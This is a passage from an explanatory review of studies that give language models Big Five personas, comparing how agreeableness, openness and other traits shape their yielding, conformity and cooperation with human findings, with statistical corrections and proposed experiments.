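Researchers know less about how the remaining traits affect yielding. In the moral debates, conscientious characters reached agreement more often, while careless or anxious characters were generally less persuasive. A character that persuades others less often doesn't necessarily give in more, because a debate can also end without agreement. The anxious character's description also includes difficulty trusting others, which could make it resist.

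In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) linked low agreeableness and high neuroticism to resisting persuasion. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a quality of a text from a model's internal activations as it reads. They trained the probes on conversations GPT-4o wrote, then had Llama 3.2 3B read conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

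The listeners in the original conversations were people, and most of them had agreed to donate, so the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to write more conversations in which persuasion failed. The final set had 232 successful conversations and 169 unsuccessful ones, and the unsuccessful group included both real and invented listeners. None of the listeners in the set was a model with an assigned personality.

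A probe estimate of low agreeableness or high neuroticism in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the listeners who refused to donate, with few false alarms. High agreeableness was only modestly useful for identifying listeners who did donate, and low neuroticism did not identify them.

The probes may have detected the refusal itself rather than a personality behind it. In one conversation, the neuroticism estimate was highest when the listener showed they didn't want to donate. In another, the agreeableness estimate dropped sharply after the listener asked a clarifying question. GPT-4.1 may also have made its refusers sound tense or rude because it associates refusing with those traits. The real participants had filled in Big Five questionnaires, so a better test would use those scores to predict who donated and leave out the invented conversations. The study provides only weak evidence about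 people, and it doesn't show how a neurotic persona affects a model.

### What low openness does to a model

Low openness probably makes models yield less to arguments. The closed-minded prompts in the belief-box experiment and the closed characters in the moral debates both had this effect, although both sets of prompts mention resistance. Closed-minded agents also reached agreement less often in a task about ranking artworks in a burning museum. In the coding teams, however, adjectives for low openness didn't produce the disagreement that adjectives for low agreeableness did. The main contrary result, from Gemma's opposed pairs, depends on a score that doesn't measure openness well.

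None of these studies contradicts Franzen and Mader, because none compared models playing characters high and low in openness against a wrong majority that gave no reasons. A model playing an open character might resist such a majority and still accept more arguments. Hellmer and colleagues found hints of a similar pattern in preschoolers.

An experiment to settle this would vary the character, the quality of the argument and the size of the majority separately. The unconventional character might be "You are Ines, who keeps bees on the roof of her office and furnishes her flat from skips", and the conventional one might be someone who has taken the same holiday every year for twenty years. Neither description mentions other people's opinions. Readiness to revise is harder to describe without mentioning the behaviour being measured, so each character would appear with and without an instruction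 to change an answer when the evidence against it is better, which gives four versions of the prompt.

Each version would face one, three or seven scripted peers, who give no argument, a weak argument or a strong one. Only one peer should give the argument while the others just state the answer, so that larger groups don't also bring more arguments. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions, or 3,600 trials per model with 100 questions per condition. The questions should be fairly hard, since models almost never follow a plainly wrong majority. The model should first answer each question alone several times. When the peers disagree with the model, they should be right on half of the questions, and there should be strong arguments for right answers as well as wrong ones.

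Suppose the conventional character yields to one silent peer on 10% of trials and to seven on 40%, while Ines yields on 10% and 20%. The larger group then raises yielding by 30 percentage points for him and 10 for her, and the 20-point difference would be the effect of independence. The instruction to revise should widen the gap between how often the model yields to strong arguments and to weak ones. If it raises yielding equally for both, it has only made the model more suggestible.

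## How large the effects are beside the human correlations

When Llama 3.1 8B played the characters in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, their agreeableness correlated at 0.87 with how often they agreed with users. Franzen and Mader found no significant link between agreeableness and conformity in 202 people, and the effect they found for openness may be as small as 0.14. At first sight, the model greatly exaggerates the trait's effect.

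But 0.87 is the highest of 13 correlations, one for each model, and the median is 0.42. The models' correlations also come from far more answers than the human ones, probably from a wider range of characters, and from measures with much less random error. Each of these differences can raise a correlation even if the trait matters no more to a model than to a person.

### Averaging over thousands of answers

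A single answer depends on much besides personality, such as the topic and the wording of the question. These other influences partly cancel out when we average many answers, so the average has a higher correlation with the trait than one answer does. If one answer has a correlation of r₁ with the trait, and any two answers have a correlation of c with each other, the average of k answers has this correlation with the trait:

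r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k - 1) × c))

Suppose r₁ is 0.10 and c is 0.05. Each person in Bern gave 6 answers, and their average would have a correlation of 0.10 × √(6 / 1.25) = 0.22 with the trait. Each character in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* gave 4,950 answers, and their average would have a correlation of 0.10 × √(4,950 / 248.45) = 0.45. The trait would look about twice as important in the second study, even though its influence on each answer is the same.

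We can estimate how much this matters for Llama. Its answers, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.05, so their variance can't exceed 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The characters' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, or a variance of 0.0064, so c was at least 0.0064 / 0.0475, or about 0.13. If c was 0.13, Llama's correlation would have been about 0.6 with six opinions, compared with 0.87 with 4,950. By the same calculation, Qwen 2.5 7B's correlation of 0.40 could fall as low as 0.16.

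Averaging does less to explain why the human correlations are weak. Franzen and Mader's significance test for the effect of payment implies that the number of wrong answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6. The standard deviation would have been about 1.1 if each participant's answers had been unrelated from one trial to the next. People who gave in once therefore tended to give in again, and c was about 0.25. At that value, thousands more line trials would raise a correlation of 0.10 only to 0.12. Testing people on several days instead of in one session might raise it more.

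### A wider range of characters

Height predicts success at basketball better in the whole population than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. In the same way, a trait predicts behaviour better among people or characters who differ more in that trait. If the personas spread u times as widely as people, a human correlation of r becomes

r_wide = u × r / √(1 + (u² - 1) × r²)

Suppose kindness correlates with a behaviour at r = 0.15 among people, and a researcher makes half the personas extremely kind and half extremely unkind, three standard deviations above and below the average person. The standard deviation of kindness is then three times as large among the personas as among people, and the correlation rises to 0.45 / √1.18 = 0.41. This calculation assumes that each step up the trait has the same effect throughout the range and that other influences on behaviour vary as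 much among personas as among people.

The characters in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* were less extreme. Llama's ratings of their agreeableness had a standard deviation of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on the original five-point scale. If that were three times the human spread, about two thirds of people would be within 0.27 points of the average, which seems too narrow. Twice the human spread is more believable, and it would mean that the correlation of 0.6 that Llama might have shown with six opinions would fall to about 0.35 among characters who differed only as much as people do.

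### Noisy measures

Random error in either measure hides part of a correlation. Psychologists call the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences its reliability. With reliabilities R_trait and R_behaviour, the correlation we observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_trait × R_behaviour)

If the true correlation is 0.25 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, we would observe a correlation of 0.25 × √0.35 ≈ 0.15. A reliability of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a questionnaire with two items per trait, like the one in Bern.

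This correction overlaps with the one for averaging, because averaging more answers makes a measure of behaviour more reliable. We should therefore apply only one of the two corrections to the behaviour score.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* had very little noise of this kind. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the same question would get the same answer. Each model also rated the characters it played. A model that misread the monk as cold would both rate him as disagreeable and play him that way, so its mistake would not weaken the correlation.

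### What the corrections do to a small human effect

A study like the one in Bern would miss a correlation of 0.10 between agreeableness and conformity about seven times in ten. Correcting that correlation for a trait reliability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.14, and adding thousands of trials would raise it to 0.17. If the personas also spread twice as widely as people, it would reach 0.33, and if they spread three times as widely, 0.47. The median correlation among the 13 models, 0.42, falls between those last two values, so the typical model need not have exaggerated the human effect.

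Six of the models had correlations above 0.47, which may exaggerate the effect of agreeableness. The starting figure of 0.10, however, is invented. If agreeableness has no effect on human conformity, no correction will produce one, and even a modest correlation in a model would be an exaggeration.

The effects are easier to compare in percentage points than as correlations. In OLMo 3 7B, where the correlation was 0.85, a character one standard deviation more agreeable agreed with users about 4 points more often. In Bern, a correlation of only 0.14 would mean that a person one standard deviation higher on the trait gave wrong answers about 4 points more often. The correlations differ so much because people's behaviour varied far more for other reasons. Agreeing with an opinion and misreporting a line are different acts, so the match proves little, but it shows that a correlation of 0.85 can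 describe a small change in behaviour.

### Assigned and observed traits

Even after these corrections, the two kinds of study measure different things. Franzen and Mader observed traits that their participants already had. An agreeable participant may also have had stricter parents or less confidence in his eyesight, so a correlation could help predict who will conform without showing that agreeableness causes conformity. Persona studies assign different traits to the same model, so any consistent difference between the personas must come from the prompt.

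The researcher also chooses how strong the treatment is. The adjective lists of Keluskar and colleagues raised GPT-4o's rate of agreement in bargaining from 1% to 71%. If a human trait changed behaviour by 4 percentage points per standard deviation, people six standard deviations apart would differ by only 24 points. The 70-point change in GPT-4o looks exaggerated by comparison, but nobody has tested people that far apart on the same task, and the prompt for one set of agents included an instruction to be "very uncooperative".

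People asked to act agreeable would be a closer human comparison. Psychologists run experiments like this, mostly on extraversion. Gallagher (2010) told people to act either in line with their usual level of conscientiousness or against it. Leikas (2025), in *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, prompted 74 people to behave agreeably for four days. Those who were already agreeable felt better and less stressed after doing so than the others did. However, Leikas measured mood, stress and fatigue, not whether anyone yielded to pressure. Similar experiments that include group pressure are hard to find.

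Such an experiment would be simple to run. The experimenter would ask some participants to be warm and kind for the next hour and others to be cold and unkind, then seat each of them in an Asch group. A model would get the same instructions and an equally difficult task. Suppose the warm people gave an average of 2.4 wrong answers out of six and the cold people 1.6, a gap of 13 percentage points, while the warm and cold versions of the model gave 4.8 and 0.6, a gap of 70. That would be good evidence that the model exaggerates the effect of warmth on conformity. Some participants might take "warm and kind" as a hint to agree with the group, but the comparison would still be fair because the wording could affect a model in the same way.

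### Milgram's experiment and the ultimatum game

Several studies have compared models with people more directly. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, in two situations where psychologists had linked Big Five traits to behaviour. They set the personas with the graded adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues, and confirmed that the models' answers to a 300-item questionnaire matched the assigned personas.

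In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Accepting a bad offer is a form of yielding. A 2007 dissertation by Mehta found that agreeable people and open people both accept unfair offers more often. The models matched people on agreeableness, but in all seven, more open characters tended to reject more offers. Rewording the prompt for GPT-4o-mini in five ways didn't change this.

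Stronger adjectives didn't always have stronger effects. Only GPT-4 responded consistently at each step from level 1 to level 9, so in the other models a "very" agreeable character could accept less often than an agreeable one.

In the version of Milgram's experiment, the model continued a story about a teacher who has to give a learner stronger and stronger shocks. The table shows the average stage at which the teacher stopped, over about 50 runs for each character.

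| Model | Least agreeable | No personality prompt | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

Bègue and colleagues found that agreeable people gave harsher shocks. All three models showed the opposite effect, so they did not exaggerate the human one. The gaps between the two characters correspond to a *d* of about 0.9 in Llama, 1.1 in DeepSeek and 6.4 in GPT-4o, equivalent to correlations of -0.40, -0.49 and -0.95.

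The agreeable teachers often apologised and expressed concern for the learner. Zakazov and colleagues think the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. Their responses favoured sympathy for the learner over cooperation with the authority, whereas agreeable people seem to have done the reverse. Safety training may have contributed, since it teaches models to avoid causing harm. The newer of two GPT-4o versions released a few months apart was much more sensitive to the "most agreeable" prompt. An update can therefore change the size of a persona's effect even if the prompt stays the same.

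More conscientious people also tended to give harsher shocks, but Zakazov and colleagues report no significant effect of conscientiousness in the models when each extreme is compared with the version without a personality prompt. When the two extremes are compared with each other, Llama's conscientious teachers continued to stage 25.3 on average and its careless ones to 19.1. This difference is in the same direction as in people and just significant at the 5% level, although one such result in three models could be chance.

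Of the four combinations of trait and task, two went against the human findings, one matched them and one showed no clear effect. But each human finding comes from only one study. Bose, Ogg and colleagues (2024) tested personality prompts in two games, including the ultimatum game (a different Bose ran the line experiment). According to Zakazov and colleagues, Bose and Ogg's team found models to be imperfect substitutes for people but saw no reversals.

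### Matched disputes

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* comes closer to a fair comparison because it draws the agents' traits from the distribution found among the human participants, which removes the difference in range. The human data are 248 conversations in which a buyer and a seller argue over a refund, bad reviews and apologies. GPT-4o mini simulated the same dispute 500 times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 250 times each.

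The paper concludes that neuroticism was the strongest predictor of results among people, while extraversion and agreeableness mattered more in the models. Each extra unit of neuroticism lowered a person's odds of accepting an offer by 23%, and each extra unit in their partner raised those odds by 31%. People were apparently more willing to settle with someone who seemed volatile. Neuroticism had no significant effect on acceptance in any of the models.

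Each extra unit of agreeableness lowered an agent's score by 2.5 to 4.5 points out of 100. The paper's main text gives no matching figure for people because the human effect wasn't significant, so we can't tell how far apart people and models were. The simulations also made agreeable agents attach more importance to the apology, based on the human data. This affects how an agent's score is calculated, so the lower scores may not come only from how agreeable agents bargained.

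Other results suggest that the models don't exaggerate the effects of personality in general. Extraverted people made more threats and appeals to rules, and so did extraverted agents run on two of the models. The coefficient was 1.74 for people, 0.95 for GPT-4o mini and 1.07 for Gemini. Both models' coefficients are smaller than the human one, though the paper doesn't test whether they differ.

Concession rates also differed much more between people and models than between personality traits. Among people high in any one of the five traits, concessions made up between 8.5% and 9.8% of what they said. For the matching groups of agents, the range was 10.5% to 12.6% in Gemini, 14.0% to 15.7% in Claude and 15.2% to 16.4% in GPT-4o mini. Claude's highly agreeable agents conceded slightly less than its other groups. A researcher who used these agents to predict how often people concede would overestimate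 it, whichever trait the agents were high in.

### Cooperation in a moving crowd

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, report a better match. They placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a virtual plane where each could move towards or away from the others. At every step, each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, choosing to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives each player a higher score whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt gave each agent's Big Five scores as numbers between 0 and 1.

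When agents could remember their last encounter with each neighbour, agreeableness correlated at 0.55 with how often they cooperated, and extraversion at 0.58 with how far they moved. Hishiki and colleagues say the results partly agree with an earlier experiment on people, and they take this as support for their model.

That experiment is too small to support much. In *An Online Experimental Framework for Cooperative Relationships*, Suzuki, Ito and colleagues (2018) had students play a similar game on computers and used questionnaire data from 20 people in one group and 13 in another. In the first group, agreeable players had more neighbours in two of the four sessions and moved less in one. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Suzuki and colleagues also compared seven psychological measures with five kinds of behaviour in each session, or 140 correlations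 for the first group. About seven of these would be significant by chance.

The students could have had the same underlying tendencies as the agents even though the experiment didn't detect them. If a short questionnaire had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.55 would appear as about 0.39, and a study of 20 people would miss that more often than not. The two studies do seem to differ on neuroticism, since neurotic students in the second group changed strategy more often, while neurotic agents changed slightly less often.

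The agents also got a reminder of their personality before every decision, which human students don't. Each agent received its trait scores again at all 500 steps and had to explain its choice in terms of its personality and past encounters.

Overall, agents with Big Five scores cooperated 26% of the time, compared with 83% for agents without them and between about 63% and 82% for the students. The agents without personalities were closer to the students, although the payoffs and group sizes differed.

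### Using personas in place of people

It is unclear whether models exaggerate the effect of agreeableness on yielding. Differences in method could account for much of the gap between 0.87 and a weak human correlation, so the gap doesn't show that they do. Exaggeration is more likely where a persona determines nearly every answer, as in Bose's line experiment, because no human study has found a trait with an effect close to that strong. But those prompts described the behaviour as well as the character, so the description of the behaviour may have caused the excess.

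When personas stand in for human participants, the direction of an effect is a bigger concern than its size. A researcher who has measured how much a model exaggerates can scale its results down, but scaling can't correct a result with the wrong sign. For example, a company that used GPT-4o personas to find out which employees would carry out a harmful order would conclude that agreeable employees would refuse early, while the best-known human study suggests they would go further than others.

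Personas can help a researcher try out materials or find a hypothesis worth testing on people. Before relying on them for more, the researcher should check that they reproduce a human result on the same task, with the same number of questions and a human range of traits. Even then, the check covers only that task. The models that matched people on agreeableness in the ultimatum game showed the reverse of the human pattern in Milgram's experiment.
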